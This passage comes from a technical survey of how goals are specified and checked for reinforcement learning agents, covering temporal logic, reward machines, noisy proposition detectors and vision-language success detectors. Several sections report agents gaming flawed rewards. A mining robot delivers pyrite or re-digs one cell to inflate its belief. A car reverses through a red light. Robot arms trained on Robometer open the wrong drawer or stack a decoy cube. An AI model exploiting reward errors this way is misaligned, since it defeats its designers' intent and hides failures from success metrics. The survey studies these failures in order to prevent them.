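The benefit of all this is that a small number of detectors supports an enormous number of goals. With n propositions, each of which may be true or false, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of true propositions. A formula without temporal operators accepts some of these sets and rejects the rest. Two formulas that accept the same sets mean the same thing, so the number of distinct meanings is the number of ways to choose which sets to accept:

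2^(2ⁿ).

Two propositions give 2⁴ = 16 meanings, and Nangue Tasse and colleagues' agent could solve the same number of combinations of "top room" and "left room". Three propositions give 256, four give 65,536, and five give 2³² = 4,294,967,296. Someone who has built five detectors can therefore state more than four billion different conditions on a single moment.

Adding time makes the number of distinct goals far larger. With five propositions, there are 32 possible sets of true propositions at each step and 32² = 1,024 possible records of two steps. Temporal formulas can pick out any collection of these records, which gives 2¹⁰²⁴ distinct goals, a number with 309 digits.

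These figures count meanings, most of which are useless. Some are impossible to satisfy, such as a ball being in the bin and on the shelf at once, and others are arbitrary lists of unrelated conditions. The figures also don't measure whether an agent can learn to achieve the goals. Composition is still attractive to people who have to build detectors, because a sixth detector squares the number of conditions they can state, whereas a sixth target photograph adds only one goal.

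### Games written as programs

Davidson and colleagues' collection of invented games gives a better idea of which goals people want to state. They contacted 192 people through the recruitment site Prolific, and 114 finished the experiment. Each person explored the simulated bedroom and then described a single-player game with a scoring system. The game had to use only what was in the room, and participants could play it and revise it. Successful participants took about 44 minutes on average. The final 98 games leave out six that were unclear or underspecified and two that were too complex to model, so they are somewhat easier to write as programs than people's goals in general.

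Every program in Davidson and colleagues' language has a section for "preferences", which describe how to play, and another for scoring. It can also specify how to set up the room and when the game ends. The researchers started from PDDL, an established language for planning problems, and changed it whenever a game contained something that PDDL could not express well. The earlier ball-throwing program uses two operators, `once` and `hold`. `once` covers a single step, such as the moment when the player holds the ball. `hold` covers every step until the next condition comes true, such as the steps when the ball is in flight. The supplement translates these operators into LTL, where `once` corresponds to "next" and `hold` to "until", but the researchers found their own notation more convenient. For scoring, a program can count every successful throw, or count each ball only once, and combine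 the counts with arithmetic. To compute the score, an interpreter modelled on reward machines turns the program into a state machine and runs it over a record of play.

Davidson and colleagues then built the Goal Program Generator, a model that generates new games. Its first part scores how much a program resembles a human game, using a weighted sum of 89 features such as the program's size and whether it uses every variable it defines. To set the weights, the researchers made 1,024 damaged copies of each human game, replacing a random piece in each copy with a new one generated from the grammar, and trained the score to rank the originals above the copies. The second part is an evolutionary search with an archive of 2,000 cells, each for a different type of game. The search repeatedly alters a stored game or crosses it with another, and keeps the result if it fills an empty cell or scores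 higher than the game already in that cell.

A grammar alone is not enough to produce sensible goals. A random sample of 6,144,000 programs from the grammar filled only 251 of the 2,000 cells, and just 11 passed a basic check for coherence. The full search filled every cell. Removing the operation that crosses two games made the results much worse, which suggests that recombining parts helps in finding good goals as well as in writing them down.

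A hundred people rated 30 human games, 30 generated games from the same cells ("matched") and 30 from cells that contained no human game ("unmatched"), without knowing which was which. The 892 evaluations gave these average ratings on a scale of 1 to 5:

| Quality | Human | Matched | Unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 3.94 | 3.92 | 3.33 |
| Fun to play | 2.52 | 2.43 | 2.07 |
| Creative | 2.32 | 2.21 | 2.14 |
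| Human-like | 2.81 | 2.67 | 2.12 |

The researchers found no statistically significant difference between human and matched games on any of seven qualities. The unmatched games were clearly worse on several, including how understandable and human-like they were. This is reasonable evidence that the language captures what makes simple games sensible, but not that the model has human creativity. The raters didn't agree with each other much, and they rated even the real human games below 3 for being human-like. They also read English descriptions that GPT-4 had written from the programs, which may have reduced differences in style. The unmatched games would probably have scored even lower if the researchers had not removed the ten that the model scored lowest.

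Connecting the goals to the room took separate work, because each of the roughly two dozen predicates listed in the supplement needs its own rule. The most common are `agent_holds` (327 uses) and `in_motion` (312), followed by `on` and `in`. Some rare ones are very specific, such as `rug_color_under`, which checks the colour of the rug beneath an object. In notes beside the list, Davidson and colleagues say they expected to implement "adjacent" as a distance below some threshold, which somebody has to choose. Players also often referred to a "building", but the simulator, despite having complete information, has no such object, only the blocks that a player has stacked.

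The interpreter leaves out a few rare predicates that were too complex to be worth implementing. To test the translations, the researchers ran all 98 programs, with 249 components in total, on the records of people playing. At least one person's actions satisfied 226 of the components. Of the other 23, 11 were very difficult but possible, and 12 depended on conditions that the interpreter did not cover. When checked against their own games, 56 of the 98 people had satisfied every component. The programs may match people's intentions better than that figure suggests, since nobody paid the players to succeed at their games.

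The study examines how people represent goals. It did not train an agent to play the games, so it does not show whether a reinforcement learning agent could learn to play them from the programs' scores.

### What 17 notations can and cannot rank

Programs, formulas and reward machines can all express goals that Markov rewards cannot, but none of them is best overall. Subramani and colleagues checked all 289 ordered pairs of their 17 notations to see whether the first is at least as expressive as the second. They found that LTL and reward machines are incomparable, since each can express rankings that the other cannot.

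LTL is poorly suited to goals with degrees of success. Suppose the red bin is the best place for the ball, the blue bin is second best and the floor is worst. If the robot's actions have predictable results, each fixed plan either satisfies a formula or doesn't, so a single formula can't rank all three outcomes. A reward machine can rank them by assigning rewards of 2, 1 and 0.

Reward machines cannot fully capture a strict "never". If the robot works beside the vase forever with no chance of touching it, its policy satisfies `G ¬touch` with probability 1. If it has any fixed chance above 0 of touching the vase on each step, it will eventually touch and break it, so the probability is 0. LTL therefore ranks the perfectly safe policy first and all the others equal. Subramani and colleagues prove that a slight change in policy can change a reward machine's score only slightly, so a reward machine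 cannot reproduce this jump from 1 to 0. Few designers would want exactly this jump, though, because it treats a one-in-a-million chance of touching the vase on each step the same as a one-in-two chance.

A more sensible strict rule would minimise the chance of a touch and consider the ball only when two policies are equally safe. Subramani and colleagues show that some priority rules of this kind do not correspond to any single numerical score for policies. Notations that keep several objectives separate and allow any ranking of the results can express these rules. But Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of the most expressive notations in their ordering is practical to optimise in general. One of these is a complete ranking of all policies, which can express any goal by definition but which nobody could write out.

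They conclude that no notation is both dominantly expressive and straightforward to optimise with current techniques. They support the claim about expressiveness with proofs, but the claim about optimisation is a judgement, since they did not study how hard each notation is to optimise, which they name as a limitation. They also consider only policies that choose an action from the current state of the environment, whereas an agent with a reward machine normally has access to the machine's state too. Many of their results, but not all, also hold for policies with memory.

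The comparison also leaves out grounding, because its reward machines, like its version of LTL, take the environment's own transitions as input, without a labelling function L. In a room with 1,000 states and 10 actions, that makes up to 1,000 × 10 × 1,000 = 10 million propositions, one for each transition. None of them means "the robot is touching the vase". To express that, a designer would have to already know every transition in which a touch occurs and join them all with "or". A second room would have different transitions and need a new list.

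## How labelling errors spread through a composed goal

When a formula joins several propositions, an error in any one of them can change the result. Suppose a goal uses five propositions and the labelling function L labels each one correctly 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, all five labels are correct at a given step with probability 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77, so almost one step in four has at least one wrong label.

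Temporal operators add to the problem. The formula `F in` ("eventually in the bin") becomes permanently true the first time L outputs `in`. If L does so falsely on 1% of steps, again independently, then a 200-step episode in which the ball never goes near the bin still counts as a success with probability 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87. The same error rate for `touch` would make `G ¬touch` fail in about 87% of 200-step episodes in which the robot never touches the vase. Missed detections matter more for "never" than for "eventually", because a touch may last only one step, while a ball that lies in the bin for ten steps gives L ten chances to detect it.

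False positives are also common because most propositions are false most of the time. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, give the example of an office with 108 squares, two of which have a coffee machine. Their sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not there is coffee on the square. If the agent is equally likely to be on any square, the probability that there really is coffee when the sensor fires is

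(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65.

About a third of this very accurate sensor's detections are therefore false.

One remedy is to require three detections in a row, as in `F (in ∧ X in ∧ X X in)`. If errors were independent, this would reduce the chance of a false success over 200 steps from 87% to about 0.02%, but the errors of real detectors are rarely independent.

### Errors that repeat

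Detector errors usually have causes that tend to last. A camera system that mistakes a reflection on the floor for the bin will probably do so again in the next frame, which looks almost the same. Two more detections then add very little evidence to the first.

Repetition also changes what an average error rate means. At one extreme, a false-positive rate of 1% could mean that L is always wrong in 1% of situations and always right in the rest. A robot that avoids the 1% has no false successes, but a robot that drives straight to one of those situations has a false success every time.

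Training can produce the second kind of robot. If the reward depends on L, a false `in` earns the same reward as a true one and may be easier to produce, so trial and error will find this shortcut. Correct rewards during training weaken this incentive but do not always remove it, because the policy still has to act on an estimate of the reward machine's state. In *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) found that simple ways of estimating this state tend to lead the agent to exploit errors in its own model.

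### The Gold Mining Problem

*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) develops this finding with a small example. A robot on a grid earns a reward of 1 for digging up gold and delivering it to a depot in the bottom-left corner. The four cells on the right edge contain gold. Two cells in the second column, closer to the depot, contain iron pyrite, which is worthless. The robot always knows where it is, but it cannot tell gold from pyrite and has only a fixed probability that each cell contains gold. Each move carries a penalty of 0.02, and digging carries none.

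The reward machine has two working states, "no gold yet" and "has gold". During training the robot receives the true rewards, but it never sees the true labels, so it has to estimate which state the machine is in. Li and colleagues compare three ways of doing this.

The naive method turns each probability into a yes or a no, with 50% as the dividing line, and runs the machine on the result:

ûₜ = δᵤ(ûₜ₋₁, σ̂ₜ),

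where σ̂ₜ is the predicted set of true propositions and ûₜ is the predicted machine state. This gives the right label for every cell except one of the pyrite cells, which the robot believes to hold gold with probability 0.6. After digging there, the robot treats it as certain that it has gold and takes its pyrite to the depot. Nothing it sees on the way can correct the mistake, because the machine has no transition from "has gold" back to "no gold yet".

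True rewards don't train this behaviour away, probably because the robot learns the value of the state "has gold" partly from trips on which it really had gold. It then treats entering that state as worthwhile, however it got there.

Independent belief updating keeps a probability for each machine state instead of choosing one. At every step it considers each possible previous state u′ and each possible set of labels σ, and adds up the probabilities of the combinations that lead to u:

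bₜ(u) = Σ bₜ₋₁(u′) · pₜ(σ), summed over all u′ and σ with δᵤ(u′, σ) = u.

In the mining example, a dig in a cell with gold probability p changes the belief in "has gold" from b to b + (1 − b)p. The robot gives one cell a probability of 0.3. The first dig there raises the belief from 0 to 0.3, the second raises it to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51, and after k digs it is 1 − 0.7ᵏ:

| Digs in the same cell | Belief under independent updating | Justified belief |
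|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.30 |

The formula treats every dig as an independent chance of finding gold, but a cell yields gold either every time or never, so the second dig provides no information. This cell is the other pyrite cell. In the experiment, the robot dug repeatedly in the same places before it went to the depot. Keeping probabilities was supposed to make the estimate more cautious, but here it let the robot become nearly certain by repeating an action that carried no penalty.

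Li and colleagues (2022) varied the size of the errors in a similar mining task. The naive method worked when errors were small but failed as soon as one cell crossed the 50% threshold. Independent updating performed poorly overall.

Li and colleagues propose temporal dependency modelling as the remedy. It predicts the machine's state directly from the whole history of observations and actions. For the mining example, they built the model by hand, with a rule that only the first dig in each cell counts. One dig in the 0.6 cell and one in the 0.3 cell then give a belief of 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.72 (if the two cells are unrelated), and further digs in either cell don't change it. With this rule, the robot learned to dig in several different cells before delivering. Most environments don't have a short list of cells to track, so in the larger experiments Li and colleagues trained a recurrent neural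 network, which carries a summary of the past from one step to the next, on histories paired with the true machine state.

### Why only the whole history is enough

To compare the methods in general, Li and colleagues ask what each could do with the best possible model. They call a method consistent if some model would make it return exactly the right probabilities for the machine's state, given everything the agent has seen and done. All three methods are consistent when the agent observes the full state of the environment, because a perfect labelling function is then possible. When the agent sees only part of the state, only temporal dependency modelling remains consistent.

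Their counterexamples can be restated with a hidden coin that shows either heads or tails for the whole episode. The machine moves from u₀ to u₁ as soon as "heads" is true and stays there. At each step, the agent has an even chance of seeing the coin.

Suppose the agent sees nothing at first. The correct belief in u₁ is then 0.5, which independent updating can represent but the naive method cannot, because it must choose a single state. If the agent then sees tails, the belief in u₁ should drop to 0, since the coin has been tails all along. But independent updating can only move probability along the machine's transitions, and none of them leads out of u₁, so the belief stays at 0.5 or more however good the labels are. A method that takes the whole history as input can use the second observation to revise the belief about the first step.

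Under the theorem, all three methods are consistent for the mining robot because it observes its full state, but two of them failed because their labels were imperfect. Temporal dependency modelling is consistent almost by definition, since its model can output any belief, including the right one, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a trained network will find that belief.

Li and colleagues also prove that replacing one label model with another never changes which behaviour is optimal. The model's output depends only on the agent's history, so the agent could in principle work it out from that history. The model helps by making a good policy easier to learn.

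### A red light and a dirty kitchen

Three larger experiments tested the methods with neural networks. In Traffic Light, the agent drives through an intersection to fetch a package and drives back home. Its camera faces forward, so it cannot see the light while reversing. If it runs a red light, it receives the penalty only when it gets home. In Kitchen, a cleaning robot starts in the foyer and must make sure three chores are done before it leaves. Each chore has a 1/3 chance of being done already, but the robot can't check until it enters the kitchen. In Colour Matching, a robot car must touch the pillar whose colour matches a word and then enter a portal. There are 18 possible colours.

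| Environment | Naive | Independent updating | Temporal dependency modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Mining | Delivers pyrite | Digs again and again in the same cells | Digs in several cells |
| Traffic Light | Reverses through the intersection, even on red | Waits for green | Waits for green |
| Kitchen | Enters and cleans | Stays outside | Enters and cleans |
| Colour Matching | Learns the task | Learns the task | Learns the task |

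The naive agent in Traffic Light reversed because the light was red less than half of the time, so when it could not see the light, its best single guess was always that it had broken no rule. The agent that used independent updating kept track of the chance that it had broken one, and it learned to face the light and wait.

In Kitchen, the ranking of the two methods reversed, and the naive agent did better. Outside the kitchen, independent updating gives each chore a new 1/3 chance of being done at every step, so its belief that a given chore has been done by step t is 1 − (2/3)ᵗ. After ten steps in the foyer, that is 98%. The agent wandered around outside until it was almost certain that the chores were done, though it had never seen the kitchen. The naive agent assumed that no chore was done, because each was more likely undone than done. This was often wrong too, but it sent the agent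 into the kitchen, where it could check. The naive agent succeeded because it erred towards treating chores as undone, and a designer could not count on that kind of error being helpful in a new task.

Colour Matching is an exception to the idea that training draws agents towards labelling errors. Only temporal dependency modelling estimated the machine's state accurately on recorded random behaviour, yet all three agents learned the task. The labels were least certain at the distance where touching a pillar begins to count, and the agents could avoid this uncertainty by moving closer. An agent can learn to take an action that removes uncertainty if the action is easy and the true reward favours it.

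In all these experiments, agents with temporal dependency modelling learned about as fast, and performed about as well by the end of training, as an "oracle" agent that had the true labels. Agents with memory but no access to the machine's structure made little progress in any of them. This is strong evidence for the method in small simulated worlds where true rewards are available during training. On a real robot, someone would have to supply those rewards.

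### The price of predicting the machine's state

Li and colleagues trained the label models on 2,000 episodes in each of the three larger environments, or 103,000 steps in Traffic Light, 397,000 in Kitchen and 3.7 million in Colour Matching. The simulator labelled every step with the true propositions and the true machine state. All three methods had equivalent data, so the amount of data does not explain the differences between them. In Traffic Light and Kitchen, the models were also updated during training on data from the agent's own behaviour. The naive method and independent updating still failed in one environment each, which suggests that more data would not have prevented these failures.

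A labelling function for `in` and `touch` can serve every formula that uses those propositions, and five detectors are enough to state billions of conditions. Temporal dependency modelling loses this reuse, which matters a great deal for composed goals. A network that predicts the state of one machine is useful only for that machine, so each new goal needs its own labelled histories. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and add that some transitions may be too rare to learn. Most collections of robot data, for instance, would contain few examples of a broken vase.

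Pretrained models make the other two methods easier to use because they can label propositions without task-specific training. In 2024, Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o pictures of the Traffic Light grid and asked it for the colour of the agent's cell. With these labels, the naive method and independent updating estimated the machine's state nearly as well as with a purpose-trained model. The test used recorded random behaviour and did not train an agent on GPT-4o's labels, so it couldn't show whether an agent would seek out the model's mistakes.

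In *RM-VLM*, Parac and Ardon (2026) trained agents on labels from Gemma-4-31B, a pretrained model that accepts images and text. They keep a separate label for each proposition but improve the belief update by accounting for how often the model misses or falsely reports each proposition, and for which propositions can be true together in each machine state. The machine also includes physical constraints. For example, if a drawer has to be unlocked before it can open, a false report that it is open cannot advance the machine while the drawer is locked.

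On four tasks for a simulated robot arm, the success rates were:

| Task | Naive | Independent updating | Structured belief | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer and the window | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Close both, then lock both | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Put the cube in the drawer | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Put the cube in the drawer and open the window | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

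The structured belief performed as well as true labels on every task except closing and locking, the only task in which the model has to recognise a closed drawer and a closed window, which it labels least reliably. On eight tasks in two simpler environments, the labels were good enough for all the methods to come within about five percentage points of the results with true labels. But when the researchers flipped 2% of the labels in a grid world, the naive method's success rate fell to 0.55 on one task and 0.70 on another, compared with 0.99 and 0.95 with Gemma's own labels. The structured belief still reached 0.79 and 0.85 on those tasks.

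This recovers much of the portability that temporal dependency modelling loses, since the error rates are tied to the propositions rather than to one machine. Estimating those rates still requires some true labels. The update also treats the labels at successive steps as independent evidence, so a mistake that lasts for many frames can still add up unless the physical constraints happen to block it.

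### Learning the machine itself from noisy labels

So far, the agent has been given the machine and has been uncertain only about which state the machine is in. Sometimes the agent has to infer the machine itself from records of past episodes. Methods that assume perfect labels look for a small machine that agrees with every record. A single false label can therefore make them learn a wrong transition, which stays in the machine for every later episode.

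Parac and colleagues designed Prob-IRM to tolerate such errors. It alternates between training a policy and revising the machine:

1. Run the policy and store the probability of each proposition at every step.
2. Draw ten definite records from each uncertain one, by deciding each proposition at random according to its probability.
3. Give more weight to records that come up often, and search for the machine with the lowest total of complexity plus penalties for the records it fails to explain.
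4. Keep using that machine until its verdicts fit poorly with how episodes actually end, then learn a new one.

The last step relies on the strong assumption that the agent always knows for certain whether an episode ended in success, failure or neither. Under this assumption, the sensors for the parts of the goal may be wrong, but something else, perhaps a person, judges the whole goal perfectly.

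*Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) described an earlier version that worked only in grid worlds. The 2026 version also handles a world of moving balls with continuous positions and speeds. The main experiments used three levels of sensor confidence, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, where 0.8 means a detection is right 80% of the time. Usually only the sensor for the first event in the task was noisy.

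Under these conditions, Prob-IRM's final performance was generally close to that of an agent with a correct handwritten machine, though it took longer to learn. The clearest exception was the task of visiting four places in order at a confidence of 0.8, where poor results on one set of maps lowered the average. An older learner that treats labels as certain solved the office tasks without noise but did much worse when noise was added. An agent with a recurrent network and no machine never solved the office tasks reliably.

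With sensors that were right 80% of the time, the agents did well on sequences of up to three places, but their performance began to drop at four and was drastically worse at five. Parac and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of clean examples, because the chance that a successful record contains no errors shrinks exponentially with the length of the task. If five detections are each right 80% of the time, all five are right in only 33% of cases.

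When all the relevant sensors were noisy, the learned machine outperformed the correct one. In the task of fetching coffee and taking it to the office, each step wrongly adds a little to the estimated probability that the agent has already finished. The training program ends an episode once the estimated probability of having finished or failed reaches 0.5, so these errors can add up and end an episode early. The learned machine let this probability build up more slowly. A goal that is exactly right may therefore produce worse behaviour than one that allows for sensor faults, although the evidence for this comes from a single simple task.

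Prob-IRM uses independent belief updating, so it shares the mining robot's weakness. In one worked example, an agent stands still on a square where the coffee sensor keeps firing, and its belief that it has coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then to 0.96. Parac and colleagues report that this had little practical effect in their experiments. But most of those experiments model a sensor only by fixed error rates, which are easier to handle than a camera that misreads the same corner every time. In one test they replaced these sensors with trained classifiers, and both Prob-IRM and the agent with the handwritten machine converged to worse policies. The classifiers differed from the simulated sensors in several ways at once, so the test does not show how much of the loss came from repeated errors.

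## Judging success from a sentence and a camera image

A success detector replaces both the labelling function and the formula with one trained model. It takes a whole sentence, such as "put the red ball in the bin", and one or more camera images, and outputs a verdict or a score. Nobody has to build a separate detector for `in` or choose the propositions in advance. However, no rule determines how "not" or "then" affects the result, so whether the model handles those words correctly depends on what it learned in training.

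### Comparing the sentence with the image

The simplest detectors use CLIP, a vision-language model from 2021 with two neural networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other turns a sentence into an embedding of the same length. Training on captioned images moves the embeddings of an image and its caption closer together and pushes mismatched ones apart. The similarity between an image's embedding and a sentence's embedding is therefore a rough measure of whether the sentence describes the image.

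Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used this similarity directly as a reward:

R(s) = (g · v(s)) / (‖g‖ ‖v(s)‖),

where g is the embedding of the sentence and v(s) is the embedding of the camera image in state s. The value is 1 if the two point in the same direction and lower the further apart they point. Training then works as follows:

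1. Compute g once.
2. Let the policy act, and store the camera images.
3. At regular intervals, embed a batch of stored images and use each one's similarity to g as the reward for that step.
4. Update the policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

The researchers trained a simulated humanoid robot on eight poses, each described in a short sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". It succeeded in every trial at five of them, including the splits and the lotus position. It managed "hands on hips" in 64% of trials and never learned to stand on one leg or cross its arms. These results come from the run with the highest CLIP score out of four, and one of the researchers judged success from videos. The images also had to look realistic. In another task, where a car had to climb a hill, training failed until the researchers added realistic textures to the plain drawing of the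 scene.

This method suits poses because a pose is visible in a single image. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, tested it on longer instructions in three games. They took recordings that matched their instructions, then broke the match by putting "do not" in front of the instruction, playing the recording backwards, swapping the order of two tasks or cutting off the second task. The similarity between recording and instruction stayed high. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent had to fetch a key, it collected rewards for falling off cliffs. In all three games, agents with these rewards scored lower than agents given only the game's own sparse reward, though the difference was small in Montezuma's Revenge.

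Huang and colleagues then deliberately introduced errors and found that false rewards did more damage than missing ones. Their remedy gives a reward only once per instruction, and only if the similarity exceeds a threshold set from known successes. It also reduces the reward for any instruction that the model detects too often. In the grid world Minigrid, this raised one agent's score from 12.4 to 37.5, but an agent rewarded only for exploring new situations reached 55.5. Compared with the exploration reward alone, combining it with the remedy did clearly better in Montezuma's Revenge, about the same in Minigrid and much worse in the third game, Crafter.

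CLIP and similar models handle negation poorly. In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) gave models a photograph and four captions, only one of them correct. On one set of photographs, CLIP chose correctly 82% of the time when the correct caption described what was there, but only 3% of the time when it described what was not there. Guessing would be correct 25% of the time. The embeddings of "a dog" and "no dog" are nearly the same, so the model often picked a caption that denied something visible in the photograph. Larger models did no better. Further training on millions of captions with negations helped, but *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that some models trained on such captions begin to match text with unrelated images.

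An older experiment suggests that neural networks can learn negation but need many examples of it. In *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent*, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) trained an agent to follow instructions in a simulated room, with rewards from the simulator rather than a learned detector. After learning to find every object in a set but lift only some of them, the agent could lift the others almost perfectly. In a similar test, it put objects on a bed or a tray with over 90% accuracy, although it had never practised putting those objects anywhere.

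For negation, the room contained two objects and the instruction was of the form "find something that is not a box". Hill and colleagues trained the agent on negations of some objects and tested it on negations of others:

| Objects negated in training | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on new negations |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 40% |
| 40 | 97% | 60% |
| 100 | 91% | 78% |

When trained on six objects, the agent did worse than chance. Hill and colleagues suspect that it had learned "not a box" as a list of the other training objects, which would exclude new objects. In a formal language, "not" applies to a new proposition without any examples.

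### Asking a model whether the task is done

The other common design is to ask a question of a model that takes both text and images as input. Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) called their version SuccessVQA in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*. People watched recordings of agents and marked the moment of success, if there was one. The researchers cut each recording into clips of eight frames, one per second, and paired each clip with a question such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?" The right answer was "yes" if the clip ended in success. They trained Flamingo, a pretrained vision-language model, to give these answers.

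Flamingo was compared with a detector built specifically for a simulated playroom. The figures are balanced accuracies, so guessing scores 50%. People score only about 88% because they sometimes disagree.

| Test | Purpose-built detector | Flamingo |
|---|---|---|
| New recordings of known tasks | 80.6% | 83.4% |
| Known tasks, new agents | 85.4% | 85.0% |
| New tasks, new agents | 49.9% | 59.3% |

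The purpose-built detector fell to chance on new tasks, while Flamingo stayed somewhat above chance. The new tasks used words that were missing from the training data. For example, they included arranging objects in a "square", while the training tasks had only arcs and triangles.

Flamingo's accuracy fell much less when the picture changed. In a test with a real robot arm inserting a medium-sized gear, switching to a different camera reduced the purpose-built detector's accuracy from 98.4% to 53.1%, but Flamingo's only from 94.4% to 89.8%.

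This design handles time only partly. A quick brush against the vase can happen between two frames taken a second apart. In the playroom, the researchers counted an episode as a success if the model output "yes" for any of its clips, so one false "yes" was enough to make a failed episode count as a success, just as one false label can make an "eventually" goal count as met.

There are several ways to turn the answer into a reward. The simplest gives 1 at the end of an episode for "yes" and 0 for "no". Another uses the probability that the model assigns to "yes", which separates confident answers from doubtful ones. A third has the model rate the robot's progress, for example on a scale from 1 to 5, so that a near miss gets a higher reward than no movement. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) compared learned progress scores with learned yes-or-no rewards on three simulated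 tasks. Policies trained on the progress scores improved nearly as fast as those trained on true rewards, while the yes-or-no rewards worked significantly worse.

### Accuracy on recorded attempts

Lee and colleagues also built a large benchmark for such models. Most collections of robot data contain successful demonstrations, which do little to teach a model to recognise failure. The researchers therefore reversed hindsight relabelling, turning successes into failures in two ways. The first was to change the instruction attached to a video. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a partial success at putting it on a shelf and a complete failure at cleaning the pot. The second was to cut the video short and keep the original instruction. GPT-5 mini described the videos, planned the new instructions and checked the results, while a smaller model wrote the instructions. The researchers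 also added recordings from RoboArena, a project in which people had scored real attempts by robots.

The test set contains 2,831 examples, and a person confirmed the label of each one. Each of 22 models watched the video and gave a score from 1 to 5. The table shows how far some of them were from the correct score on average:

| Rank | Model | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | RoboReward 8B | 0.665 |
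| 2 | GPT-5 mini | 0.691 |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 0.811 |
| 4 | RoboReward 4B | 0.845 |
| 5 | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 |
| 11 | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 |
| 22 | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1.607 |

If the five scores were equally common, always answering 3 would give an average error of 1.2, so the weakest model may do worse than that constant answer. The general-purpose models date from 2025 or earlier, so the table is weak evidence about the best ones available now. GPT-5 mini's second place may also be partly because it helped create the labels, despite the human check.

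The averages hide large differences between robots and scenes. Gemini 3 Pro's error was 0.37 on one set of recordings and 1.49 on another. Scores under the rubric also depend only on the final state, so the benchmark, like a target photograph, can't cover goals about what must never happen.

More accurate reward models did lead to better policies. In the simulated tasks, the correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the success of the policy trained on it was 0.83. Lee and colleagues then trained a real robot arm on two tasks and tested each policy 20 times:

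| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, argue that progress scores are a poor fit for failed attempts, because it is unclear how much progress a robot has made if it picks up a marker and then drops it. Saying which of two attempts was better is easier. Their model, Robometer, learns progress scores from successful demonstrations and also learns to pick the better of two videos. The pairs include successes and failures at the same task, videos of different tasks, and videos of successes with part of the footage reversed.

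Liang and colleagues measured how well each version of Robometer ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts, on a scale from −1 to 1. The version trained on progress alone scored 0.31. Adding comparisons raised the score to 0.54, and including failed attempts in the comparisons raised it to 0.64. On a real robot, training with Robometer raised a policy's success rate from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% for the smaller RoboReward model. The researchers found that RoboReward often gave its highest score when the robot had picked up the wrong object.

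### What a policy learns from these rewards

Training produces new behaviour that a test on recorded attempts doesn't cover, and training favours whatever behaviour the reward model scores highly. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a policy trained to assemble a nut earned steadily higher rewards from a vision-language model but never completed the task.

Checking the success rate easily reveals that failure, but *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports one that is harder to see. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The only reward was Robometer's estimate of the probability of success, based on eight frames from each attempt. The researchers used the simulator's exact record, which Robometer never received, to sort the attempts into successes, failures in which the robot opened the upper drawer further,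 and other failures. As a control, they trained the same policy on the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened.

They also ran some of the trained policies on a real robot arm, with 120 trials for each row of the table:

| Reward used in training | Success, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Success, real | Wrong drawer, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 17% | 14% | 11% | 8% |
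| Robometer | 27% | 25% | 18% | 24% |
| RoboReward 8B | 23% | 26% | not tested | not tested |
| Simulator's measure | 31% | 16% | 20% | 10% |

With Robometer's reward, the success rate went up, but the robot also opened the wrong drawer much more often, both in simulation and on the real arm. The success rate alone would not have revealed this problem. The reward fairly clearly caused it, since the control used the same task and training method. The real-world estimate of the difference is less precise than the simulated one, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 percentage points.

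The cause was a failure of grounding. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. It could recognise a robot opening a drawer, but which drawer the instruction named had little effect on its scores.

In a second task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a block, with another cube nearby as a decoy. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with a cube from one of the two starting positions, whichever cube it was. When an almost identical red decoy stood in that position, training raised the share of attempts that stacked the decoy from 20% to 69%. When the two cubes swapped places, training lowered the share from 18% to zero. In both arrangements, the robot had learned to use the cube from the higher-scoring position, which made it seem to have learned the colour in one and ignored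 it in the other.

### Why a low average error is not enough

Robometer had passed the usual accuracy test on the initial policy's attempts. A randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure 85.0% of the time. But 352 of the 424 failures achieved little or nothing, and successes outscored those 91.4% of the time. Against the 72 wrong-drawer failures, the figure was only 53.9%, barely better than chance. The overall result is the weighted average:

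(352 × 0.914 + 72 × 0.539) / 424 ≈ 0.850.

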